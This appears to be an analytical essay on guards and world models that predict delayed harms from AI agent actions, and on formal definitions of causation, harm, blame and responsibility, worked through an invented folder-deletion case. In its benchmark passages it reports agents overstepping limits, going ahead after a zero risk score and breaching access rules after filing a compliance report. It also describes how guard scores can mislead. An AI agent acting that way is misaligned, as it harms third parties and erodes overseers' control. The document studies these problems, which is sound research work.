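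Optional prediction made two of the models less safe, but enforced prediction made all four safer on these digital tasks. On IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks, enforcement raised the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe only for Gemini, from 20.4% to 33.0%, and lowered it for the other three models. Enforcement used about 6.3 times as many tokens as no prediction on the digital tasks and about 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

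Agents sometimes ignored optional prediction, but that only partly explains its weak effect. On the digital tasks, agents asked for a prediction in 25% to 47% of runs, depending on the model, and after asking they changed their next action about nine times in ten. Yet the recorded rate of corrections from an unsafe action to a safe one was 0% to 20%. In some runs, the agent treated a risk score of zero as permission to go ahead with what it had already prepared. One agent filed a compliance report after such a score, and the benchmark then recorded a breach of its access rules.

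Zhao and colleagues stopped recorded runs at various points and had world models predict whether a particular later action would be risky. That action came at most five actions after the proposed one on digital tasks and two on household tasks. The models often had high overall accuracy because most actions are harmless, but their recall, the share of risky actions that a model correctly flags, was often low. For several models, recall dropped sharply beyond the proposed action, though it didn't fall steadily with distance, and for some it later rose again.

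This result is discouraging for longer forecasts, but predicting an agent's action five steps ahead is a different problem from predicting the effect of a deleted folder nineteen days later. To predict a later action, a model has to guess which of many possible steps the agent will take. The agent's later choices matter much less for the folder, because the deletion is already enough to make the payment job fail if that job needs the file. That effect is hard to predict because the model lacks information about the present, such as whether the job needs the file.

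### Irrelevant explanations and inverted warnings

To find out whether agents use the content of predictions, Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback from the enforced guard. In one version, they replaced the explanation with unrelated text, such as a remark about the number of folders in the workspace. In another, they inverted the prediction, so that the guard blocked actions it had judged safe and allowed those it had judged risky. They also tried replacing predictions with real results, by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. For Qwen3.5-27B on the digital tasks, the scores were as follows:

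| Feedback | Safety | Task completion |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant explanations | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Inverted predictions | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results from a copy | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The guard with inverted judgements got the highest safety score, probably because most proposed actions had looked safe, so it blocked most of them and the agent could do little good or harm. Gemini-3.7-Flash scored a perfect 100 on safety this way, but only 4.7 on task completion. A maintenance agent that never managed to delete anything would do equally well on safety but fail to free any disk space.

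The version with irrelevant explanations changed only the explanation and other guidance, and kept the guard's original judgement about whether the action was risky. The guard could therefore still block the right actions. This makes the result harder to interpret as a sign that safety gains need not depend on valid predictions, which is how Zhao and colleagues read it. The agent no longer received the reason for a block, which would explain why it completed fewer tasks. Gemini's safety also fell when its explanations were irrelevant, so the content of the explanations matters for at least some models.

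An agent may also be unable to follow good advice. In one household run, an agent was about to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and advised switching off the strip, but the simulated strip had no switch. The agent proposed pouring again. The strip was still live, but this time the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7. The guard therefore let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

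Running the action in a copy shows its immediate result without guesswork, but Qwen's safety score was still only 84.7. A copy would also be of little use to the company in the invented case. The deletion would succeed in a copy of its storage, as it does in the original, and the test would end there. The late payments would appear only if the copy included the partner's payment system and ran for another nineteen days.

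### When a correct warning counts as a false alarm

All these results depend on how the researchers decided which actions or runs were unsafe. For OS-Harm, Chen and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the agent had kept to the policies. Where a benchmark didn't mark the first hazardous step, Lin and colleagues had a language model propose one, and two people then checked it against the recorded run. The timing results exclude runs where the trace didn't clearly show where the hazard began. Xiong and colleagues trained Vanguard on simulated runs labelled by GPT-5.5 and tested it with each benchmark's own scoring method. In Zhao and colleagues' accuracy test, the correct answer came from a later action in the same recorded run.

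None of these methods would count the late payments as harm, because the recorded run ends before they happen. A guard that predicted them would therefore lose points. Suppose the company tests two guards on 1,000 recorded sessions, and its agent deletes a folder with a silent log in each one. If the earlier estimate of 1.2% holds, about 12 of the deletions later delay somebody's payments. The recordings don't show these delays, so all 1,000 sessions are labeled "safe".

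| | Guard that warns about exactly the 12 harmful deletions | Guard that never warns |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy according to the labels | 98.8% | 100% |
| False alarms according to the labels | 12 | 0 |
| Harmful deletions it warns about | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The guard in the middle column would need information from outside the trace, but the test would rank it below a program that does nothing. Recall wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because it is the share of labelled risks that a guard catches, and no risks are labelled here.

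As with ProbGuard, the same labels can spoil training. DreamGuard's target for every step of these sessions would be zero, and Vanguard would be rewarded for answering "safe". A language model might at first reasonably treat old shared folders as risky, then learn not to from training on sessions that all seemed to end well.

Zhao and colleagues' household benchmark goes beyond the trace by checking the state of the simulated home at the end of a task. Like the judge that Setia and colleagues built, it misses any harm that occurs later or outside the test environment. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks mostly concern immediate violations and lack delayed or cumulative harms, which makes it hard to assess how well a guard identifies long-term risks.

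A benchmark for the deleted folder would have to keep its simulated world running after the agent's session ends. It would include the partner's jobs, move the clock forward by at least a month and then check the payments. It should also contain pairs of worlds like w and w′, in which the agent receives the same information but the deletion does harm in only one. No guard can tell from that information alone which of the two worlds it is in, so the benchmark should reward guards whose risk estimates match how often harm occurs. It could also give credit when a guard gets the agent to ask the partner or to keep the folder recoverable.

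The designers of such a benchmark would still have to think of the payment job before they could include it. Complaints from partners can reveal failures that nobody anticipated, so the company could use them to correct the labels on its old sessions. But each new label would be correct only if the agent's deletion caused the failure.

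## When an action counts as the cause of a later harm

The proposition *h* is true when payments are late *because of* a deletion, so deciding whether a run violated G ¬h requires deciding what "because" requires. Deleting old shared folders may often break scheduled jobs, but that general tendency does not settle whether this deletion delayed these thousand payments. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls this a question of *actual causality*, which concerns particular events. For example, the claim that David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused the cancer he got last year is about an actual cause, whereas "smoking causes lung cancer" describes a tendency.

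The standard legal test is the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. It usually gives the right answer, but it fails in a situation that could easily arise at the company.

### The deletion as a set of equations

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and equations. Each equation computes the value of one variable from the values of others. Three variables are enough for the deleted folder, and each is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false:

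- *Agent*: the agent deletes the folder on day 1.
- *Needed*: the payment job needs the file on day 20.
- *Late*: the payments are late.

The only equation so far is

*Late* = *Needed* ∧ *Agent*,

where ∧ means "and". Factors outside the model, called the context, give *Agent* and *Needed* the value 1, so *Late* is 1 too.

The equation also covers changes that never took place. To find out what would have happened if the agent had left the folder alone, we set *Agent* to 0, whatever value the context gives it, and recompute everything that depends on it. Halpern writes this intervention as [*Agent* ← 0]. Setting *Agent* to 0 makes *Late* 0, so the deletion passes the but-for test.

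*Needed* also counts as a cause under this test, because the payments would have been on time if the job had not needed the file. The test doesn't identify a single cause, and neither do the more elaborate definitions below.

### A script that would have deleted the folder anyway

Suppose that the company also runs a cleanup script every night, and that the shared folder is on its list for day 2. The script finds nothing to delete that night because the agent has already removed the folder. Two more variables describe this. *Listed* means that the folder is on the script's list, and *Script* means that the script deletes it. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the equations are

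*Script* = *Listed* ∧ ¬*Agent*

*Late* = *Needed* ∧ (*Agent* ∨ *Script*).

In the actual context, *Agent*, *Listed* and *Needed* are all 1, so *Script* is 0 and *Late* is 1. If we set *Agent* to 0, *Script* becomes 1 and *Late* stays 1. The payments would have been late anyway, so the deletion fails the but-for test. This result is hard to accept, because the agent removed the file from the folder and nothing else touched it.

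Philosophers call this pre-emption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Suzy's throw also fails the but-for test, but almost everyone would say it broke the bottle.

Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition for such cases in 2001 and revised it in 2005. The modified version of 2015 is the simplest. It has three conditions for X = x to be an actual cause of an event φ, where X may be one variable or several:

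- **AC1.** X = x and φ both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is a set of variables W such that, if we hold W at its actual values w and change X to some other value x′, φ does not happen. In symbols, [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2. Otherwise, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping it and sneezing would count as a cause too.

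The agent's deletion satisfies all three conditions. *Agent* and *Late* are both 1, so AC1 holds. For AC2, let W contain only *Script*, whose actual value is 0. Then [*Agent* ← 0, *Script* ← 0] makes *Late* 0, so AC2 holds. AC3 holds because *Agent* is a single variable.

Holding *Script* at 0 is the important step. The modified definition permits it because the script did not delete the folder, and W can take only values that actually occurred. Earlier versions also allowed values that never occurred, and needed a further condition to prevent absurd results. The script's list is not a cause, because *Script* is already 0 and setting *Listed* to 0 changes nothing, whatever the choice of W.

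In Run D, the partner's own staff removed the file a week before the agent deleted the folder, which puts the agent in the script's position. The file is missing whether or not the agent acts, and no actual fact we could hold fixed would change this. The staff's removal, not the agent's deletion, is an actual cause of the late payments.

Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causality is the "right" one, and that the best one can do is show that a definition is useful.

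### From causing to harming

Causing an outcome is not yet harming somebody, since many outcomes are welcome. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, therefore add three things to a causal model: a variable O for the outcome, a utility function u that measures how good each outcome is for the person affected, and a *default utility* d that serves as a baseline. The event X = x, with actual outcome o, harms the person if there is an alternative x′ for which

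- **H1.** u(o) < d, and
- **H2.** X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than some outcome o′, with u(o) < u(o′).

H2 uses the modified definition of actual cause. Suppose on-time payments have utility 1 for the partner, late payments have utility 0, and the default utility is 1. H1 holds because the late payments' utility of 0 is below the default. H2 holds because, with *Script* fixed at 0, deleting the folder rather than leaving it alone caused late payments rather than on-time ones. So the agent harmed the partner by deleting the folder, even though the script was waiting.

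Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from an older philosophical account, on which an action harms you if you would have been better off without it. They compare the actual action a with a *default action* ā. For a finite number of outcomes, the harm is

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)),

where the sum runs over the outcomes y*. Here x stands for the circumstances, y for the actual outcome and Y_ā for the outcome that the default action would have produced. The formula goes through everything that might have happened under the default action and averages the utility that the person lost by comparison.

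The default action is to leave the folder alone. Without the script, the payments would certainly have been on time, so the harm is 1 · max(0, 1 − 0) = 1. With the script, they would certainly have been late, so the harm is 1 · max(0, 0 − 0) = 0, and on this measure the agent did the partner no harm.

The formula can also give answers in between. Suppose that the script fails one night in ten and never tries the same folder twice. The payments would then have been on time with probability 0.1, so with $50,000 at stake the harm is $5,000. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, would put it at the full $50,000. They take the largest value of

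max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

over all the contrasts that satisfy the causal part of H2. How reliable the script was makes no difference, because either way it deleted nothing.

Richens and colleagues can find harm in the pre-emption case because their general definition lets the person asking exclude certain causal paths. In their example, Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs moments before Eve would have done so. If we exclude the path from Alice's action to Eve's, Eve still does nothing in the imagined world where Alice refrains, so Bob keeps his clubs. Excluding the path from *Agent* to *Script* likewise keeps the script idle in the imagined world, so the payments are on time and the harm is 1.

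| Situation | But-for cause? | Actual cause? | Harm (Beckers and colleagues) | Basic counterfactual harm | Path through the script excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No script | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| The script would have deleted the folder on day 2 | No | Yes | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| The partner's staff had already removed the file | No | No | No | 0 | 0 |

### What may be held fixed

The path-specific calculation is the same as [*Agent* ← 0, *Script* ← 0], but the two groups differ over who decides what stays fixed. The modified Halpern-Pearl definition requires only that *some* choice of W works. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of paths to whoever asks the question. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller extra freedom to tailor the result, and they want a principled way of choosing the paths.

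Richens and colleagues answer that some questions about harm are ambiguous, and illustrate this with two stories. In one, a thief takes $1 from Bob because she can see that a better thief is about to take $2. In the other, Bob's captor is about to torture him to death, and a bystander who can't reach Bob shoots him so that he dies painlessly. The two causal models are identical apart from the names of the variables. Richens and colleagues judge that the thief harmed Bob, because they exclude the causal path through the other wrongdoer. They include that path in the second story, and so judge that the bystander did not harm Bob in the sense that matters morally.

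If the utilities and the default are the same in both stories, a single formula has to treat them alike. Beckers and colleagues classify both as harm but not *strict* harm, a narrower category that applies only if the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse. (The agent's deletion counts as strict harm, because the payments would have been exactly as late with the script.) This classification is reasonable for both stories, but it doesn't explain why we feel so differently about them.

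A more serious objection is that if we can choose any W, we can find harm where there is none. In an appendix, Richens and colleagues describe a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will kill him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier will die either way. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved him. The officer's inaction is therefore an actual cause of the death, and by H1 and H2 it harmed the soldier.

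The same thing can happen with the folder. Suppose the agent leaves the folder alone and the script deletes it. The agent could have sent the partner a copy of the file, but the partner's security software would have destroyed the copy on arrival. If we hold fixed that the security software destroyed nothing, sending a copy would have kept the payments on time. So the agent's failure to send a useless copy counts as harming the partner.

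The same step, holding fixed that some threat stayed idle, gave the welcome answer about the cleanup script. The difference seems to be that the agent's deletion removed the file, while the officer, and the agent that sent no copy, stood by as something else did the damage. The definition does not account for that difference. Richens and colleagues conclude that being an actual cause of a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. Judging by these examples, that seems right, at least where the supposed cause is an omission. A 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* restates the case against Richens and colleagues but does not discuss the soldier.

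### The choice of a default

The two groups also disagree about a medical example. A disease kills half of those who get it. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, yet doctors prefer Treatment 1.

Richens and colleagues use "no treatment" as the default. Treatment 1 then harms nobody, and Treatment 2 harms 10% of patients, those it kills who would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues compare all the options at once and use recovery as the default. By their count, Treatment 2 harms 20% of patients. Treatment 1 harms 16%, because 20% of patients die under it and four-fifths of those would have survived under Treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues object that, if the default is "no treatment", a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Richens and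 colleagues reply that this fits ordinary medical usage, in which people call a drug less beneficial if it works less well than another, and harmful only if it does worse than no drug.

Whether deleting the folder counts as a harm depends on the baseline, even if the causal facts stay the same. If the company had promised in writing to keep the folder, the natural default utility d would be that of on-time payments, and the natural default action would be to leave the folder alone. But suppose instead that one of the partner's engineers had pointed the job at the folder years ago without asking, and that the company clears out old folders every quarter. The company could argue that the partner had no claim to the file and set d at the utility of late payments. H1 would then require 0 < 0, which is false, so the deletion would not count as a harm. Or the company could name routine deletion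 as the default action, in which case the formula would compare the deletion with itself and return a harm of 0.

Neither group denies that the verdict depends on the choice of default. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a customer who leaves no tip, which harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. They count this flexibility as a merit, because people who disagree about harm can at least say exactly where they disagree. Richens and colleagues compare the default to the baseline in a drug trial, which the experimenter also has to choose. These are fair replies to the charge that the definitions are confused, but they are less help to a company in a dispute, where each side will choose the default that suits it. The company and its partner would do better to agree on a default before anything goes wrong.

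The two kinds of default also fail in different cases. A default action can give the wrong answer if one equates it with correct conduct. A doctor who follows the guidelines and sets off a rare allergic reaction has surely harmed the patient, but as Beckers and colleagues point out, comparing the treatment with what the guidelines prescribe gives a harm of zero. Richens and colleagues say that this misreads them, because their default is only a point of comparison, and in this case the comparison should be with no treatment.

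A default utility can give the wrong verdict when several people affect the same outcome. If an insurer pays the partner $50,000 the same week, the partner is no worse off than the default, so H1 fails and the deletion counts as harmless. Richens et al. give the example of a thief whose victim is reimbursed by a kind colleague. Or suppose a consultant has a copy of the file and doesn't think to send it. The deletion counts as harm only if the default is punctual payments, but with that default the consultant's failure to send the file also satisfies H1 and H2. If each party has a separate default action instead, the agent's can be leaving the folder alone and the consultant's can be doing nothing, so that only the agent did harm.

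### Other people's decisions, and things nobody did

Nineteen days leave plenty of time for other people to act. Suppose that the payment job checks its files on day 19 and warns an engineer at the partner firm, who could restore the file from a backup but dismisses the warning. Then

*Late* = *Needed* ∧ *Agent* ∧ *Dismissed*.

The deletion and the dismissal are both but-for causes. A person's decision is a variable like any other in these models, so it doesn't cancel the causes that came before it.

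Many people would still say that the engineer's decision matters more than the deletion, or even replaces it as the cause. The equations can't express this. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) concluded that there must be more to causality than structural equations, and combined them with a theory of defaults, which describes what normally happens. The dismissal stands out as abnormal if engineers at the partner firm nearly always act on such warnings, but not if they get two hundred false ones a day. Courts have their own rules for intervening decisions.

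Excluding paths can help here, but the results are unstable. Richens and colleagues suggest leaving out paths that run through other agents' actions when the question is how harmful an action is in itself. That worked for the cleanup script. But suppose the job could have run without the missing file, and the engineer noticed it was missing and halted all payments as a precaution. The deletion then affects the partner only through the engineer's decision. If we exclude that path, the engineer halts the payments in the imagined world too, so the harm of the deletion is 0. If we include it, the harm is 1. A company that always excluded other people's decisions would therefore find harm when the payments would have failed anyway, but none when they would have gone through without the deletion.

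The definition allows the absence of an action to be a cause, which is sensible, since failing to feed a pet can kill it. But this gives the late payments many more but-for causes, including the agent's failure to ask the partner, the manager's failure to protect the folder, and the partner's failure to keep a second copy. A default can shorten the list by excluding failures to do things that nobody had reason to expect. The default does not settle how much responsibility each remaining cause carries.

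The answer also depends on which options the model contains. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path and steers into a safety fence. This injures the driver, Bob, but a collision would have injured him more. The manufacturer gave the car two options, to do nothing or to hit the fence. In a model with only those options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob claims he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If the model includes an alert as a third option, and Bob is right, the car strictly harmed him.

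Adding a third option has a similar effect on the pre-emption case. If the agent can only delete the file or leave it alone, the deletion fails the but-for test because of the script. If the agent can also tell the partner, who then copies the file, the payments would have been on time under that option with or without the script. The deletion is then a but-for cause without holding anything fixed. Someone defending the agent will say that telling the partner was never part of its job, and the equations can't settle that either.

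Leaving out a variable can matter just as much. Suppose that an investigator ignores the order of events and writes

*Late* = *Needed* ∧ (*Agent* ∨ *Listed*).

Setting *Agent* to 0 no longer prevents the late payments, because *Listed* is 1 and this model has no variable for the script's inaction to hold fixed. Only changing both *Agent* and *Listed* prevents them, so the actual cause is the pair. The agent's deletion is only *part of a cause*, and so is the listing, even though the list had no effect. The first model is better because it records that the script deleted nothing, but an investigator must already know that to include it.

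### Causes in a history of actions

Structural equations suit a handful of variables, but an agent's run is a long sequence of actions, and it is not obvious which variables to extract from it. *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (Liu and Belle, 2025) defines causes directly for such sequences. The situation calculus is a logic for describing when each action is possible and how it changes the facts, and a history in it is the list of actions that took place.

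Liu and Belle look for the shortest opening stretch of the history that meets two conditions. The effect must hold from the end of that stretch through the rest of the history. The effect must also not occur if we delete the stretch and any later actions that become impossible without it.

In one history, the agent clears a cache and deletes the folder, and then the partner's job runs. If the effect is "the file is missing", the cause is the first two actions. Clearing the cache is irrelevant, but it is included because the cause always starts at the beginning of the history. If the effect is "payments are late", the cause is the entire history, because nothing is late until the job has run. The cause of any delayed harm must likewise extend to the harm, so on day 20 it would contain everything that anyone recorded in nineteen days.

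The definition also has difficulty with pre-emption, as Liu and Belle acknowledge. Suppose the history includes the script's run on day 2, when it found nothing. If we remove the agent's actions, the script finds the folder and deletes it, so the file is still missing. The stretch therefore has to include the script's run as well. But if we model the script as unable to run without a folder to delete, the history has no entry for it, and the stretch ends with the agent's deletion. So the verdict on the same events depends on whether the model lets the script run when there is nothing to delete.

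An earlier definition, which Batusov and Soutchanski proposed in 2018 and Liu and Belle restate, does better on this example. It works backwards from the late payments. The job's run made them late, so the run is the direct cause. The run had that effect only because the file was missing, and the agent had deleted the file, so the deletion is an indirect cause. Neither the cache nor the idle script appears in this chain. Liu and Belle prove that every cause in such a chain also lies within the opening stretch that their own definition picks out. They prefer their definition for its simplicity and its counterfactual basis, but do not claim that it is strictly better. The backward search looks more useful, though, for finding the step that led to a delayed harm.

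### Why the trace cannot settle the matter

All of these methods need information that the maintenance agent's trace does not contain. Of the five variables in the pre-emption model, the trace records only *Agent*. The script's list is in another system at the company, and only the partner firm knows whether the job needed the file and whether the payments were late. The deletion caused late payments in run A but not in runs B and D, even though all three leave the same trace.

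More logs would give the values of the variables but not the equations, which describe what would have happened in circumstances that never arose. For instance, if the payment job can fall back on last month's file, a missing file does not by itself make payments late. The partner's engineers may know whether it can, or they could find out by running the job on a test system without the file.

The definitions differ in how much an investigator has to find out. Under the but-for test, the investigator must rule out every script, quota and employee that might have removed the file later. To show that the deletion was an actual cause, the investigator only has to establish that the file was in the folder when the agent deleted it, that nobody put it back, and that the job failed because it was missing. A backup cause that never acted can be held fixed as inactive, even if nobody ever discovers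 it. This is a considerable practical advantage when a harm runs through two organisations.

Whether an action caused a harm doesn't depend on what the agent knew. The deletion would have been a cause of the late payments whether or not the agent had opened a configuration file that named the payment job.

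## What responsibility requires of an agent that could not see the harm

Suppose maintenance agents at two companies each delete a shared folder, which delays a partner's payments. One had just read a configuration file that named the partner's payment job, while the other had found no sign that anybody used the folder. Both caused the harm, but most people would judge the first more harshly. Researchers have tried to make that difference precise in two ways. One is to weigh an agent's part in the harm by what it believed beforehand. The other is to determine whether the agent, with the information it had, could have acted in a way that was certain to avoid the harm.

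### Responsibility of 1, blame of 0.012

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, first give causes a degree. Let k be the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on the action alone. The degree of responsibility is then

1 / (1 + k),

or 0 if the action is not a cause at all. When a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any single vote could decide the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

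In the basic version of the folder case, the payments would have been on time without the deletion. Nothing else has to change, so k = 0 and the agent's degree of responsibility is 1. Now suppose that on the same afternoon a second agent, which tidies up access rights, withdraws the partner's permission to read the folder. Either action is enough to stop the payment job. To make the deletion decisive, we have to change one other fact, the withdrawal, so k = 1 and each agent has a degree of 1/2. (This calculation uses an older version of the Halpern-Pearl definition of cause. Under the 2015 version, the cause is the pair of actions, and each is only part of it.)

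A degree of responsibility measures how much redundancy there was, and the degrees for one outcome need not add up to 1. In the version where the partner's engineer dismissed a warning, the deletion and the dismissal each have a degree of 1. Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to assess how well a system tolerates faults. If the partner kept its file in two places, each copy would have a degree of 1/2 for the payments being on time, and losing one copy would not delay them.

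None of this depends on what the agent knew. For that, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility. The agent considers several situations s possible before it acts, and gives each a probability:

blame = Σₛ Pr(s) · responsibility in s.

The maintenance agent had checked the folder's access log and found no entries. By the company's figures, that left a 1.2% chance that somebody used the folder. The agent's degree of responsibility for deleting it is 1 if somebody did and 0 if nobody did, so its blame is 0.012 · 1 + 0.988 · 0 = 0.012. If the agent also knew that the other agent was about to withdraw the partner's access, its blame would be half that, 0.006.

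The agent may also be unsure how the world works. If it thought that half of all payment jobs could fall back on last month's file, its blame would again fall to 0.006.

The degree of blame depends on which decision we assess. Each deletion gets a low figure when assessed alone. But somebody at the company may have decided to send the agent through 200 folders with silent logs. Given the same beliefs, the chance that at least one deletion would delay somebody's payments was about 90%, so the blame for that decision is about 0.9.

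### Beliefs the agent had and beliefs it should have had

An agent that assigns the harm zero probability has no blame for it, even if it formed that belief carelessly. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes the opposite error in a firing squad where only one rifle holds a live bullet. A marksman who wrongly believes he has the live bullet can have a blame of 1 relative to his own beliefs, even though his shot did nothing and his degree of responsibility is 0.

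Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies from a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor didn't know about the danger, so the blame is 0 relative to the doctor's actual beliefs. But a lawyer could argue that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The blame is high relative to what the doctor would then have believed.

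The maintenance agent's blame likewise depends on how far it should have looked. If reading the access log was enough, its blame stays at 0.012. If it should have asked the partner, its blame is close to 1, because the partner would have told it about the payment job. The formula doesn't determine which standard applies, so somebody has to set one, preferably before the agent starts work.

Blame can also be calculated from what people believe afterwards. Chockler and Halpern borrow an example in which a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. Before anyone is ill, the spraying costs the neighbour an expected $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that the spraying caused it, so the farmer's blame is 1/3, and his share of the cost would be $100. On day 20, once everybody knows that the agent's deletion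 caused the failure, its blame by this measure is 1. That figure is reasonable for working out what happened, but it is a poor guide to how the agent should have acted on day 1.

### What an agent can do without knowing

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave alternative actions out of their definitions. The agent's blame is therefore 0.012 whether it could have asked the partner with a single message or could not ask anyone. Accounts of strategic responsibility start from the alternatives instead.

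They treat the situation as a game. Before the agent moves, chance or other people have settled whether anybody needs the folder. The agent can't tell these two states apart, so they form what game theorists call an information set. A strategy assigns an action to every state, but the agent can follow it only if it is *uniform*, meaning that it assigns the same action wherever the agent has the same information.

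| Strategy | Somebody needs the folder | Nobody needs it | Uniform? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it | Payments late | Space freed | Yes |
| Leave it | No harm | Space wasted | Yes |
| Ask the partner, then delete it only if nobody needs it | No harm | Space freed | Yes |
| Delete it only if nobody needs it, without asking | No harm | Space freed | No |

The third strategy follows the rule even though the agent ends up acting differently in the two states. Its first action, asking, is the same in both, and the agent acts differently only after the partner's reply lets it tell them apart. So an agent that deletes the folder without asking, and has no idea that anybody needs it, may still have had a way to avoid the harm.

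In *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information* (2019), Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues define a group as responsible for an outcome that has occurred if, at some earlier point in the history, the group had a uniform strategy that would have avoided the outcome whatever everyone else did, and no smaller group had such a strategy.

In their example, a king dies after four visitors drop pills into his wine. Two bring poison, 1 gram and 3 grams, and two bring an antidote, 3 grams and 5 grams. A gram of one cancels a gram of the other, and 4 or more grams of either left over are fatal. None of the four alone could have guaranteed the king's survival whatever the others did. The visitor with 5 grams of antidote could have guaranteed it together with any one of the others, and so could the other three together.

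Yazdanpanah and colleagues turn this into individual shares using the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result. Members join a group one at a time, and each member's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which their arrival gives the group the power to avoid the outcome. The visitor with 5 grams gets half of the responsibility and the others get a sixth each.

### Causal and strategic responsibility

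Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, argue that the 2019 definition doesn't take enough account of ignorance. The 2019 definition requires the group's alternative strategy to be uniform, but the strategy has to succeed only from the state the group was actually in. Baier and colleagues require it to succeed from every state in the group's information set.

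To see the difference, suppose the agent has nobody to ask, and the company cares about disk space as well as payments. Let *wrong* be true if the agent deletes a folder that somebody needs or keeps one that nobody needs. The agent deletes the folder, which the partner needed. "Leave it" is a uniform strategy and would have been right in this case, so the agent is responsible for *wrong* by the 2019 definition. But the agent couldn't tell whether anybody needed the folder, and leaving it would have been wrong if nobody did. Baier and colleagues would therefore not hold the agent strategically responsible. Their version seems better here, because under the 2019 definition the agent is responsible for failing to guess correctly.

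They also define *causal* responsibility, which disregards what the players knew. A player is causally responsible for an outcome if a different strategy would have avoided it, with everyone else's strategies and all chance events held fixed. By this standard the agent is responsible for *wrong*, since leaving that particular folder alone would have avoided it. Together, the two notions express the ordinary judgment that the agent caused the outcome but couldn't have known it would.

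In the firing squad, the marksman with the live bullet has all the causal responsibility. None of the ten could have been sure of saving the prisoner by holding fire, so only the squad as a whole is strategically responsible, and each marksman's share is 1/10. Chockler and Halpern's formula also gives each marksman a blame of 1/10, if all ten think that any of them could have the bullet. The two measures happen to agree in this example, but an agent that could have asked the partner has a strategic responsibility of 1 and a blame of 0.012.

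Baier and colleagues prove that, when a structural causal model is translated into a game, causal responsibility picks out exactly the but-for causes. This joins the two approaches but brings back the difficulty with the cleanup script that would have deleted the folder on day 2. Neither the agent nor the employee who put the folder on the script's list could have prevented the late payments alone, so each gets half of the responsibility. Baier and colleagues accept such results. They object to holding "the script deleted nothing" fixed, because that was nobody's decision. They also point out that if two assassins shoot the same person, we blame both, even if one bullet arrives first. That is persuasive for assassins, who both chose to kill, but less so for an employee whose list entry had no effect.

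*Forward* responsibility describes who can guarantee from the outset that something bad won't happen. A group has it exactly when it contains a strategically responsible group for every possible run that ends badly, and no smaller group does. Before deploying an agent, a company could therefore use the same game to find out which people and programs would have to cooperate to keep the partner's payments on time.

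### Alternatives that are never worse

*Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) expresses outcomes in a temporal logic for finite traces. In its example, a robot looks after a plant and doesn't know whether it will rain. If the plant dies because neither the robot nor the rain watered it, the robot is *passively* responsible, because it could have prevented the death given the weather.

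Passive responsibility is a weak charge, because an alternative that would have worked this time might have done worse in other weather. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore add *inexcusable* passive responsibility, which not knowing the weather does not excuse. It requires an alternative strategy that would have avoided the outcome this time and that does at least as well as the robot's own strategy in every kind of weather the robot had to allow for.

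*Anticipated* responsibility applies the same test before the robot acts. The robot anticipates inexcusable responsibility if it would incur it under at least one possible course of the weather. De Giacomo and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when some other strategy is never worse than the robot's own and sometimes better. There is always a strategy that no other strategy improves on in this way, so an agent can always avoid inexcusable responsibility by choosing one, even if it can't rule out the bad outcome.

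In the folder case, asking the partner first is never worse than deleting at once, provided the partner answers correctly. If the partner might answer wrongly or not at all, asking can be worse, because it may lead the agent to keep a folder that nobody needs.

A model of the folder case would also have to keep the agent in the game, doing nothing, until day 20, because in this logic a run ends when the agent stops.

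Here is how the accounts judge an agent that deleted a folder somebody needed:

| | Could ask, judged on *wrong* | Nobody to ask, judged on *wrong* | Nobody to ask, judged on late payments only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame, from the agent's own beliefs | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| Causal responsibility | Yes | Yes | Yes |
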